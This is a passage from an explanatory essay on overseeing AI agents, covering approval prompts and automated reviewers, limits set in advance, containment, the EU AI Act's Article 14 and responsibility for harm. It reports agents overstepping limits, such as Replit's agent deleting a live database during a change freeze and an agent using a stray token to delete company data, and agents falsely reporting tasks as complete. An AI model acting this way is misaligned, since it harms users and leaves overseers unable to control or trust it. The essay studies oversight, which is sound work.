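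Stating the scope in a sentence helped the agents even more. When the researchers repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. Real users would get weaker results, because the researchers took their sentences from the answer key and made them complete.

This is also the best argument for asking the user. The developer knows whose files she meant, and no reviewer can work that out from an ambiguous request. A user who approves five actions in six without reading them wastes this advantage, but a good, well-timed question could settle what even a more powerful reviewer would have to guess.

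Some errors come from missing facts rather than missing rules. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. In Yang and colleagues' common test procedure, with the scope stated, reviewers that didn't receive such output missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% for those that did. Anthropic withholds tool output from its reviewer, partly because adding it along with the agent's messages had made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. More context can help or hurt a reviewer's accuracy, depending on whether it includes the fact needed to judge the action.

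### Where human review still matters

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial reason to prefer longer, uninterrupted runs. The commands in its experiment were clearly dangerous, the kind the reviewer's rules describe best. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that 89% would be too optimistic for ambiguous cases.

The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may read prompts more carefully when their own database is at risk. We don't know how much more carefully, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the automated reviewer.

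Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment's result but is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

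Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its earlier account of auto mode, it said that anyone who carefully approves every action would arguably be worse off with the automated reviewer. This is compatible with the experiment, which measured how people answer one prompt in a long series. The testers' 13.6% doesn't show how well an engineer would do if she examined two planned changes to a live database each week, with time to read them and knowledge of what they are for.

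Auto mode uses people less well when it falls back to manual approval after repeated blocks. By then the agent may have worked alone for an hour, and the user has to judge its next request without having followed the work. In Yan's study, people approved nearly half of the out-of-scope actions that a model passed to them. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the prompt would work better if it included the user's original instruction and the steps that led to the request.

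## Limits set before the agent acts

Many approval prompts cover decisions the user has already made. Someone who lets an agent delete temporary files on Monday will usually let it do so on Tuesday. The user could instead decide once, before the agent starts. In what Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight, the overseer sets limits and conditions in advance, the agent works within them, and the overseer revises them after inspecting what it did.

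One argument for setting limits before the agent acts is that both detailed and summary reviews have drawbacks. An overseer who reviews every action takes back the work she delegated. If she reviews only totals, such as a weekly count of declined meetings, the agent can work freely, but she can see a harmful pattern only after the harm is done.

Some approaches fall between these two options. Software can hold back all of a task's outgoing messages and check them together, as Cordon does, and users can review a plan instead of every step. But a plan for handling a week's mail contains very little about how the agent will treat the four-hundredth message. Baum and colleagues want to supplement live intervention, not abolish it, and they count deciding when the agent must stop and call a human as part of the work done before the agent starts.

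Managers have long set limits before delegating work. Baum and colleagues cite the management theorist Peter Drucker, who described a manager who sets goals and constraints, stays out of the way while a subordinate does the job, and then assesses the result. But a human subordinate learns many unwritten expectations, and the manager can check by asking "do you see why this matters". Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent has no such professional upbringing, so the overseer has to make her expectations explicit. This is a little too strong, since a language model's training text covers plenty about how offices work. The overseer doesn't need to tell most models that a reference letter is confidential, but she does need to tell them what her research group has promised its funder.

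### Proximal and distal reasons

Most of what the overseer has to write down is what philosophers call distal reasons. These are broader than proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, as when someone declines a meeting because the slot is taken. A distal reason may be a plan, a value, or a duty that comes with a job, such as a supervisor's duty to make time for her students.

A system can respond perfectly to proximal reasons and still ignore distal ones. Baum and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Giulio Mecacci, in which a self-driving car slows, merges and yields correctly, so someone checking each manoeuvre would find no mistake, but the car disregards the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

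In this literature, a system "tracks" a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behavior. The overseer could test for this by running the same week of old messages through the agent twice, once with her duty to students in its instructions and once without. If the agent declines the same meetings both times, the sentence about students had no effect on those decisions.

### One week with the correspondence agent

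Baum and colleagues call the written result a normative agenda and divide it into four parts. Their running example is a research-group leader whose agent handles her mail. The entries and numbers here are illustrative, but the week's two main incidents come from their paper.

| Part of the agenda | What it settles | Her first version |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent is for, and which goal wins in a conflict | Answer routine mail within a day, but keep her mornings free |
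| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | May schedule and decline meetings and turn down unsolicited press requests; may not commit money |
| Considerations | What to weigh when no rule decides the case | Good relations with collaborators; confidentiality of unpublished work |
| Escalation conditions | When the agent must stop and call her | Someone threatens a complaint, or two parts of the agenda conflict |

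The cycle begins with specification. She writes the agenda on Sunday and tries it on last month's mail in a test environment. The agent accepts every conference invitation there, so she adds a limit on travel. Much of the rest of the specification comes from her job. Her university already has a confidentiality policy, for example, so she only has to decide whether to be stricter.

On Tuesday, a long-standing collaborator, writing this time as a journalist, asks for an interview. The agent may refuse under the press rule, but under the agenda it should also keep good relations with collaborators. Because the two passages conflict, the agent sends them with the request to the person it works for, and carries on with the other mail. She accepts the interview two hours later. The delay does no harm because the agent leaves the request unanswered until she decides.

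On Friday she reviews the week's record, sorted by who asked for what. The agent declined 12 of the 20 supervision meetings that students requested (60%) and 18 of the 60 meetings that everyone else requested (30%). Each refusal had a good immediate reason, since students tend to ask at short notice, when collaborators and journalists already have the slots. But the gap between the two rates is about 2.4 times the typical chance variation, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

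She had never written down that students come first, and may not have fully realised she thought so. Baum and colleagues regard such discoveries as the main purpose of inspection. She now adds the duty to her considerations and reserves two hours a week for students. She also requires the agent to call her before it declines a third student in any week, so if the pattern returns, she will hear of it after two refusals instead of twelve.

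The twelve students have still been refused. She can write to them and find new times, but she can't undo every mistake this way. In another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, always to someone with a plausible reason to see it. An inspection on Friday would reveal this, but the recipients could have read the manuscript by then. The first version of the agenda therefore needs its strictest limits on irreversible actions, and she can easily relax any that prove too tight a week later.

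### How much live intervention other frameworks keep

*Architecting Human-AI Systems for Effective Collaboration and Oversight* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) adds other positions to the familiar "in" and "on" the loop, including human-over-the-loop. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) describes this as a position of power over the system's goals and constraints. That description does not require anyone to be able to step in while the system runs. Singh's doctoral thesis, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, contains a similar idea, indirect oversight, in which the overseer gives warnings or information or changes a set point, like turning down a thermostat instead of shutting off the boiler.

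Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar on human oversight, treat live intervention as one of three layers of oversight. In a hospital, real-time oversight is a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight is a developer watching for declining accuracy across many patients and retraining the model, and compliance oversight includes a compliance officer's power to insist on retraining. People in one layer can pass problems they can't fix to another. But Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems in which many models or agents interact, and they suggest that such systems may also need guardrails before deployment.

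Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user:

| User's role | What the user mainly does | How the user can step in while the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work | Has full control, and the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can take over the agent's part at any time |
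| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences | Can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over |
| Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and supplies things like passwords | Answers when the agent asks, partly on conditions chosen beforehand |
| Observer | Reads the activity log | Has only an emergency off-switch |

The approver's role is closest to the research-group leader's, because the approver decides in advance what needs her approval. An observer gets the least help, because she has to notice the problem in a log, understand it and act in time, and her only option is to stop everything.

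Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that even a very capable agent can work under close direction. They distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised all day without much risk. A developer can therefore make an agent safer by giving it fewer tools or by having it ask more often, though only asking more often takes up the overseer's time.

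Under one proposal, an independent body would certify the highest level, out of five, at which an agent may operate, and the developer would renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses these five levels to classify companies' own agents, with stricter controls for higher levels.

Baum and colleagues present human-over-the-loop and the Dagstuhl framework as signs that researchers are converging on anticipatory oversight. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because Baum, Langer and Laux also helped write the Dagstuhl framework. Singh and Szajnfarber provide more independent evidence.

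### Enforcing the limits

An agenda that exists only as text in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it. Baum and colleagues list three ways to make an agent follow its agenda. Alignment means training or instructing the model to respond to the reasons in the agenda. Internal containment builds restrictions into the agent's own decision process. In GRACE, a design they cite, one module determines which kinds of action are permissible, a second chooses among them, and a guard enforces the result. External containment puts the restrictions in the software and services around the agent, so they apply whatever the model decides.

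Four kinds of external containment are common. The first is restricted permissions. An email service keeps a list of what each account or program may do, and if the owner withholds the right to send, the service rejects every attempt. These rights are usually coarse. The research-group leader wants her agent to send replies but not manuscripts, and a general right to send covers both. She may do better to deny the agent access to the manuscript folder. The agent then can't forward the manuscripts, but it also can't answer a co-author's questions about them.

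A sandbox confines the agent's programs to certain folders and network addresses. Inside it, a coding agent can delete any file in a copy of the project but can't reach the live database. In OpenAI's illustrative count, more than nine in ten of its coding agent's actions stayed in the sandbox. This measures how much reviewing a sandbox saves, not how much harm it prevents. A sandbox also doesn't restrict actions the agent is allowed to take outside it, such as sending an email.

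A spending cap makes the payment service refuse any charge above a limit. The cap has to apply to the total as well as to single payments, since an agent with a $100 limit per payment could still make fifty payments of $99. If the daily cap is $300 and the owner checks the account once a week, she can lose at most $2,100 before she looks. She can also choose the cap based on the most she is willing to lose between checks. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but nothing stopped the router from exceeding it.

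Expiring credentials are access tokens that stop working after a set time. They protect mainly against forgotten keys, like the token the agent at PocketOS found in an unrelated file. If that token had expired, the agent could not have used it to delete the company's data. But expiry limits how long an agent has access, not what it can do in that time, and the deletion took nine seconds. If software renews the token automatically, expiry hardly restrains the agent. A token without the right to delete volumes would have protected the data better.

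All four limits work only if the agent can't change them. If the agent can edit the settings file that contains its spending cap, the cap is only an instruction that the agent could disregard.

These limits are useful because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time. Suppose they cover 80% of harmful actions and work in 95% of those cases, so that they stop 76% on their own. If a live overseer catches 59% of the rest, as in the five-link chain with every link at 0.9, the two together stop about 90%. If she has so little time that she catches only 7% of the rest, they still stop about 78%. These figures are illustrative and probably overstate how much the overseer catches, because when nobody has thought to forbid a harm, often nobody is looking for it either.

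However, external limits can't enforce the considerations in an agenda. No permission setting can make an agent give students' requests more weight, for example. That depends on the model, which may struggle with material as messy as an inbox. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models do well on tidy moral test cases but have difficulty picking out the morally relevant details in messier material.

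Tests by Yang and colleagues show the clearest measured effect of setting limits in advance. Three coding agents stopped proposing out-of-scope actions once a sentence in the request stated the scope. That sentence was unusually complete, but no technical barrier enforced it.

### When the agent has to ask

Escalation conditions bring back live intervention for selected cases. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes that companies manage these conditions in one separate component rather than in each agent's code. For each condition, the company specifies when the agent must ask, who should answer, what kind of answer it needs (an approval, a correction or just a look) and which channel the request goes through. A large refund might go to a finance manager by text message, and a minor question about wording to a shared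 inbox.

A designer also has to decide what the agent does if nobody answers its request for approval. If it waits, it can't act without approval. If it goes ahead after ten minutes, for example, the overseer has to object within that time, and she may miss the request if she is in a meeting.

Software can check some conditions without relying on the agent's judgment, such as whether a payment is above $200 or a recipient isn't on a list. Other conditions depend on the model recognising that a case is unusual or that it is unsure. Suppose the correspondence agent handles 1,600 messages a week and gets 16 wrong. It is unsure about 80 messages, including 10 of the 16. If it escalates all 80 and the research-group leader spends two minutes on each, she can catch 10 mistakes in 2 hours and 40 minutes. The other six go out because the agent was confident about them. A more cautious setting would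 catch some of the six, but she would have to read many more messages, and the agent's most confident mistakes would still get through.

Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people keep approving similar actions, the company may be able to let the agent take them without asking. This is risky because people may be approving the actions only because they are tired. The company would have better grounds for relaxing the approval requirement if someone had checked a sample of the approved actions and found that they turned out well.

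### Four points of failure

Baum and colleagues identify four points at which anticipatory oversight can break down.

A specification failure occurs when the overseer leaves something important out of the agenda or gets it wrong. For example, the research-group leader's first version of the agenda didn't mention students.

In a translation failure, the agenda is sound but the system implements it incorrectly. Suppose she forbids the agent to send unpublished manuscripts outside the group, and the software implements this by blocking attachments with "draft" in the file name. The agent can still send a manuscript called "final_v3". A revision can also fail to reach part of the system, for instance if she changes the agenda on Friday but a sub-agent keeps working from Thursday's copy.

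A compliance failure occurs when the agent breaks a limit and nothing stops it. Replit's agent did this when it deleted a live database during a change freeze. The rule was clear, but no technical barrier enforced it.

An inspection failure occurs when nobody properly compares what the agent did with the agenda. The research-group leader might skip her Friday review during a busy month, or the log might count declined meetings without recording who asked for them. A log can also be false. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers deliberately provoked failures in working agents, and some agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they weren't.

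Any of these failures can produce the same symptom. If students keep getting refusals, she may never have written the rule, the software may have dropped it, the agent may have ignored it, or the problem may have been recorded for weeks in a log nobody read. To find the cause, she would have to compare her own text with the instructions that reached the model and with an independent record of its actions. In the OpenClaw case, the user believed that her instruction had disappeared when the software summarised the session, which would be a failure of translation. If the model still had the instruction and deleted her emails anyway, it was a failure of compliance. It isn't clear from the public accounts which happened, and the two failures have different remedies.

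### An illusion of control?

Anticipatory oversight produces a lot of paperwork. A company can write an agenda, hold monthly inspections and file the minutes without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues take this objection seriously and call the result "oversight theatre".

They reply that three features of their proposal make the illusion easier to spot. A real agenda contains reasons, not just a checklist, a real inspection examines patterns across many actions, and the person in charge must answer for the outcome whether or not she completed the paperwork. They admit that people can still be fooled.

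The admission is needed because a company that is good at paperwork can write down reasons too. A change in behaviour would be harder to fake, so an auditor could ask how many inspections in the past year led to a revision, and then check whether the agent acted differently afterwards. If nobody has revised the agenda after a year of varied work, either it is remarkably good or nobody is reading it.

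### Cases that nobody foresees

The other objection is that nobody can list in advance everything an agent should and shouldn't do. Baum and colleagues agree. They think no list of rules can be complete, because the same fact can be a reason for doing something in one situation and a reason against it in another. For example, the fact that a request comes from a journalist can be a reason to decline it, but not if the journalist is an old collaborator. They reply that the agenda only needs to state the reasons the overseer can already put into words, in a form she can revise when new cases show what she missed.

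This answers the objection well for small, frequent and repairable mistakes, since the overseer can learn from the first few. It is a weak answer for a rare and irreversible mistake, which may happen before anyone has reason to revise the agenda. Escalation conditions for unfamiliar cases help only if the agent recognises them as unfamiliar. External limits offer better protection because they can restrict whole classes of action without anyone predicting the exact mistake. For example, a database owner can forbid all agents from deleting the backups without having foreseen a credentials problem in a test environment.

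Baum and colleagues are stricter about high-risk uses. They argue that overseers must be able to express their reasons in the system, check the agent's actions against those reasons, and revise the reasons with reliable effect. Judging from the evidence on deployed agents, they think current systems don't yet allow this in any demanding sense. If a use requires anticipatory oversight and the system can't support it, they think the organisation should postpone deployment.

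### What researchers have tested

Very little of this has direct evidence behind it. Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account and leave open how people write agendas in practice and how well inspection works as the number of actions grows. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a decision to the other, which is useful to know, but they found this by filling in the template, not by observing anyone oversee a system. Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by gradually increasing a user's help until the agent succeeds, but they report no results.

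*Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, by Singh and Szajnfarber, simulates several arrangements for guiding troops through possible minefields. An AI system working alone took 76 minutes on average and hit at least one mine in a fifth of the runs. When a human could reject the AI's less certain judgments and have them redone, the average rose to 102 minutes and the troops hit no mines. But that human checks judgments before the troops act on them. The simulation didn't include human-over-the-loop, and its simulated approver never got tired.

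A proper test of the full cycle would give some overseers an agenda to write and revise, give others ordinary approval prompts, and compare the harm and hours of work in each group over several months. The closest study so far, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), covers only inspection. It followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference.

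Better software helped with some of this. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the task more interesting, and they valued a feature for sharing examples with one another. But they still doubted that their feedback mattered. They had some reason to, since the lecturer wanted to check its quality first, and the team used it to update the assistant only once during the study. The study covered eight tutors on one course and didn't measure how many faults they caught, so it can't show whether inspection works. But it suggests that people will find it hard to keep inspecting a system if they rarely see their work change what the system does.

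## Legal duties and responsibility when intervention was impossible

The European Union adopted the AI Act in June 2024, before AI agents were widely available. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It divides oversight into separate abilities, so readers can check which conditions for a successful intervention the lawmakers included.

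### What Article 14 requires

Under paragraph 1, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. Paragraph 2 gives the purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Paragraph 4 then lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table sets that list, as it stands in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law, beside failures that could still defeat an attentive overseer:

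| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | The harm is spread over many actions that each look normal |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output (automation bias) | She is suspicious, but the screen doesn't show the fault |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The output is right, but the system reached it by a bad method |
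| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Other people have already acted on the output |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | The harm happens before she can press the button |

Point (e) requires more than a stop button, because the system has to end up in a safe state. Stopping an agent halfway through a database migration, for example, might not meet this requirement.

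Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline for human intervention, whereas the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines supervised weapons as ones that operators can stop before damage becomes unacceptable. Suppose a payment system has a stop button that takes a second to work, but each payment becomes final in half a second. The provider could claim to have met paragraph 4(e) of Article 14, which covers the ability to stop the system. The claim should fail, because a stop that always comes too late doesn't minimise the risk, as paragraph 2 requires, and the oversight isn't effective. But a regulator would have to reach that conclusion by interpreting general wording, since no rule sets a minimum time.

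Paragraph 5 adds a requirement for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In practice their mistakes will overlap, since both people are comparing the same two faces. If each wrongly confirms one false match in five, both will confirm more than the one in 25 expected if their mistakes were independent. The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

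### Who owes the duties, and from when

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This division fits Passi and Singh's view that builders and deployers should share the work of making oversight possible.

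Suppose a hospital buys a triage system. The provider has failed in its duty if the stop command doesn't reach the software, and the hospital has failed in its duty if it assigns oversight to a clerk whom the doctors are free to ignore. Neither article places a duty on the clerk personally.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change the wording of Article 14.

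A system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the duties start to apply can keep selling the same model unchanged. Providers that revise their agents every few months may lose this exemption quickly, depending on what counts as a significant change.

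The Omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. A separate change loosened the general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 14 still requires that the people overseeing a system can understand it.

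### Which agents the rules cover

Most of the agents described so far would probably fall outside Article 14, because sorting mail and fixing code are not high-risk uses under the Act. The status of general-purpose agents is less clear. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A company that markets an agent as able to do any office job, including hiring, could therefore have duties under Article 14.

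A provider can't avoid these duties by adding a human to the system. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. Otherwise, a provider could add an approval button, call the system low-risk, and never have to show that anyone could use the button well.

The draft guidelines are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. The European Commission has promised separate guidance on how to meet the requirements. Its official advice on agents so far is a short answer on its help pages, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* The Commission says there that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing rules cover them, but it calls its thinking on them "only preliminary".

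According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor and the Commission both characterise agents by the limited human involvement in the intermediate steps of their work. A provider of a high-risk agent must therefore make effective oversight possible for a system whose main selling point is that nobody has to watch each step.

### Whether limits set in advance can satisfy Article 14

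Baum and colleagues argue that part of the answer is the normative agenda, the written limits and priorities that an overseer gives an agent before it starts. They match their proposal to the list in paragraph 4. For point (a), the overseer can use records to compare the agent's actions with her agenda. An agenda that includes reasons also helps her interpret what the agent did, as point (c) requires. She can meet points (d) and (e) by revising the agenda and by using outside controls that halt the agent and call her.

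The wording of Article 14 creates two difficulties for this reading. Paragraph 1 concerns oversight of systems "during the period in which they are in use", and point (e) is about interrupting a system in operation. Someone who wrote good instructions on Sunday but can't reach the agent on Tuesday doesn't seem able to interrupt it. Baum and Laux leave open whether a person who only sets limits in advance counts as a human overseer under their definition.

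One reply is that the period of use is longer than a single task. An agent that handles mail for a year is still in use when its overseer reads the log on a Friday afternoon and changes its limits. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" also leaves room for functions that people can only adjust beforehand, such as a car's automatic emergency braking.

The more persuasive reading is that limits set in advance can count towards effective oversight but can't replace a stop function where one would be useful. Baum and colleagues propose something close to this. They don't claim that every deployment that falls short of their standard would break the law. Whether a deployment did so would depend on its risks and setting, and no court can rule on a breach of Article 14 before the article applies.

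Under Article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Baum and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. If it did, the deployers who took the most care over an agent's limits would take on the most legal obligations, which would give deployers a good reason to write fewer limits.

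### Taking part in a decision or being able to correct it

Article 22 of the EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, instead gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can usually contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

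Read literally, Article 22 depends on whether a human took part in the decision. If a bank's software rejects a loan application and an officer signs the rejection without reading it, the decision was not solely automated in the literal sense, but no one oversaw it. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may therefore protect people better, because it concerns whether the overseer could monitor and correct the system, even if she takes no part in most decisions.

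The contrast is less sharp in practice. European data protection authorities have long advised that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority to change the decision, so the signature alone shouldn't protect the bank. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, where lenders relied heavily on a credit agency's score, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. Having a human at the bank therefore doesn't settle the matter if the score has in effect already determined the outcome.

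The two rules can also fail in different ways. A person who approves everything can satisfy a law that requires only human participation, while a system can comply with a law that requires only a stop button even when its overseer acts too late.

### Requiring proof that oversight works

Ben Green's 2022 study, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from different jurisdictions. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep the discretion to override an algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms by creating the appearance of a safeguard.

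Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Nuclear regulation already has something like the first half of this, since American plants have to time their crews before they can rely on a manual action. An equivalent test for an agent would resemble Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands. If a company's overseers caught as few of those commands as Anthropic's testers did, the company could hardly keep describing approval prompts as an effective safeguard.

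Defenders of human oversight mostly accept Green's evidence but disagree about what follows from it. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that overseers can be incompetent or have bad incentives. He compares them to politicians, whom democracies also don't trust, and proposes institutional checks on overseers instead of giving up on them. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person may also justify a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, or slow the process down, and a test of error detection would not measure these benefits.

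That objection is fair for loan refusals or asylum decisions, where people may want a human to hear them out. It is weaker when a company cites human oversight as the reason its agent won't delete a customer's data. The whole purpose of oversight there is to catch errors, so Green's demand for evidence seems right. The better objection is that such evidence is hard to get. In a 2025 paper on testing compliance with oversight rules, Langer, Lazar and Baum note that checklists take few resources but may not show whether oversight works, while proper experiments take many resources and depend on the setting. A company that updates its agent every month can't easily repeat a large experiment for each update.

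Singapore took a lighter approach in January 2026, when its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI. Under the framework, organisations should choose suitable uses and limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data before deployment. They should also decide which significant points require human approval, apply technical controls such as testing and lists of permitted services, and inform and train the people who use the agent.

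The Singapore framework suits agents better than a general demand for human oversight, because it reserves human approval for the most important steps and relies on limits for the rest. It also warns about automation bias. But the framework is voluntary, and choosing the right checkpoints doesn't ensure that reviewers will recognise a dangerous request.

### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which oversight fails and the blame falls on the nearest human, who had little control over what happened. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame.

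One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only the signal sent to the valve, not whether it was actually open. The operators watching the panel thought the valve was closed and cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the early blame went to them, even though the panel didn't show the information they needed.

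A law that requires a human overseer can make it more likely that a person is blamed for harm she could not have prevented, because it guarantees that someone had the job of preventing it. The AI Act's duties fall on companies, but an employer can still discipline the overseer and the public can still blame her. In a milder case, commenters blamed the OpenClaw user for not typing the right word.

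Elish's argument rests on a few closely studied accidents, so it can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Operators do sometimes cause accidents through carelessness. To tell carelessness from unfair blame, an investigator has to establish what the operator could see, how long she had to act and whether her commands worked, before deciding whether she should have done better.

### Feeling responsible without a real choice

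An experiment on drone oversight suggests that screen design can change how responsible people feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people each watch ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In every video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm signalled the participant to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

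A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or only one action. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available, so participants with one option only had to click it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed with statements about responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7.

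People with one option felt less responsible for a crash than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to it and known less about the situation. The other three groups didn't differ significantly from each other. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't vary significantly either. For the AI system, the paper reports a significant difference in one place and no change in another.

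Restricting the human's options made oversight more accurate only when a single option remained. Cutting six options to four or two brought no measurable improvement. The design that prevented the most crashes therefore left the human nothing to do but click, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human in that role at all.

No one in any group could have prevented the crash in the tenth video, which makes it more troubling that the people who had been offered a choice felt more responsible at the end. They gave their ratings only once, so they may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have avoided. But if the appearance of choice is enough to make people feel responsible, a company could get an overseer to accept the blame by giving her several buttons that don't help. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. One in their study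 was the option to reject all the actions, which could not have saved the drone. Participants seem to have realized this, because they chose it in fewer than 2% of decisions.

The participants were not trained overseers, and nothing real was at stake. The study also measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. By Sterz and colleagues' standard, no participant was morally responsible for failing to prevent the crash in the tenth video.

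### Answering for harm without being at fault

If the overseer couldn't have stopped the harm, and nobody else foresaw it, no one may seem responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks the gap disappears once we separate blame from answerability, which is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it affected.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener starts from a case by Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be unfair to blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to shrug and drive on, and the parents are entitled to ask him what happened and whether he took care. Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this strict moral answerability because it doesn't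 depend on fault.

This differs from strict liability in law, under which a careful person may still have to pay compensation or face punishment. The lorry driver can clear himself of blame by showing that he was careful, but he still has to give an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and is sorry.

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. On his view, people answer for what reflects their judgment, and a driver who made no mistake has no judgment to defend or revise. Shoemaker also argues that to be answerable for a harm, one must have had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and the driver had none when the child ran out. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity to check his brakes and keep to the speed limit, and that those precautions were already a response to the reasons against hitting anyone.

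Baum, Kiener and colleagues apply this to AI agents. Suppose the research-group leader's agent sends a collaborator's confidential draft to the wrong person, though nothing in its past behaviour suggested it would. She couldn't have stopped it, but she owes the collaborator an explanation because she chose to delegate her mail and set the agent's limits. She can avoid blame by showing that those limits were reasonable. She may deserve some blame if she never mentioned confidentiality or skipped her inspections for months. If her limits were sound and the software failed to apply them, the provider must answer for the harm too. Two parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so a claim against one doesn't remove the other's responsibility.

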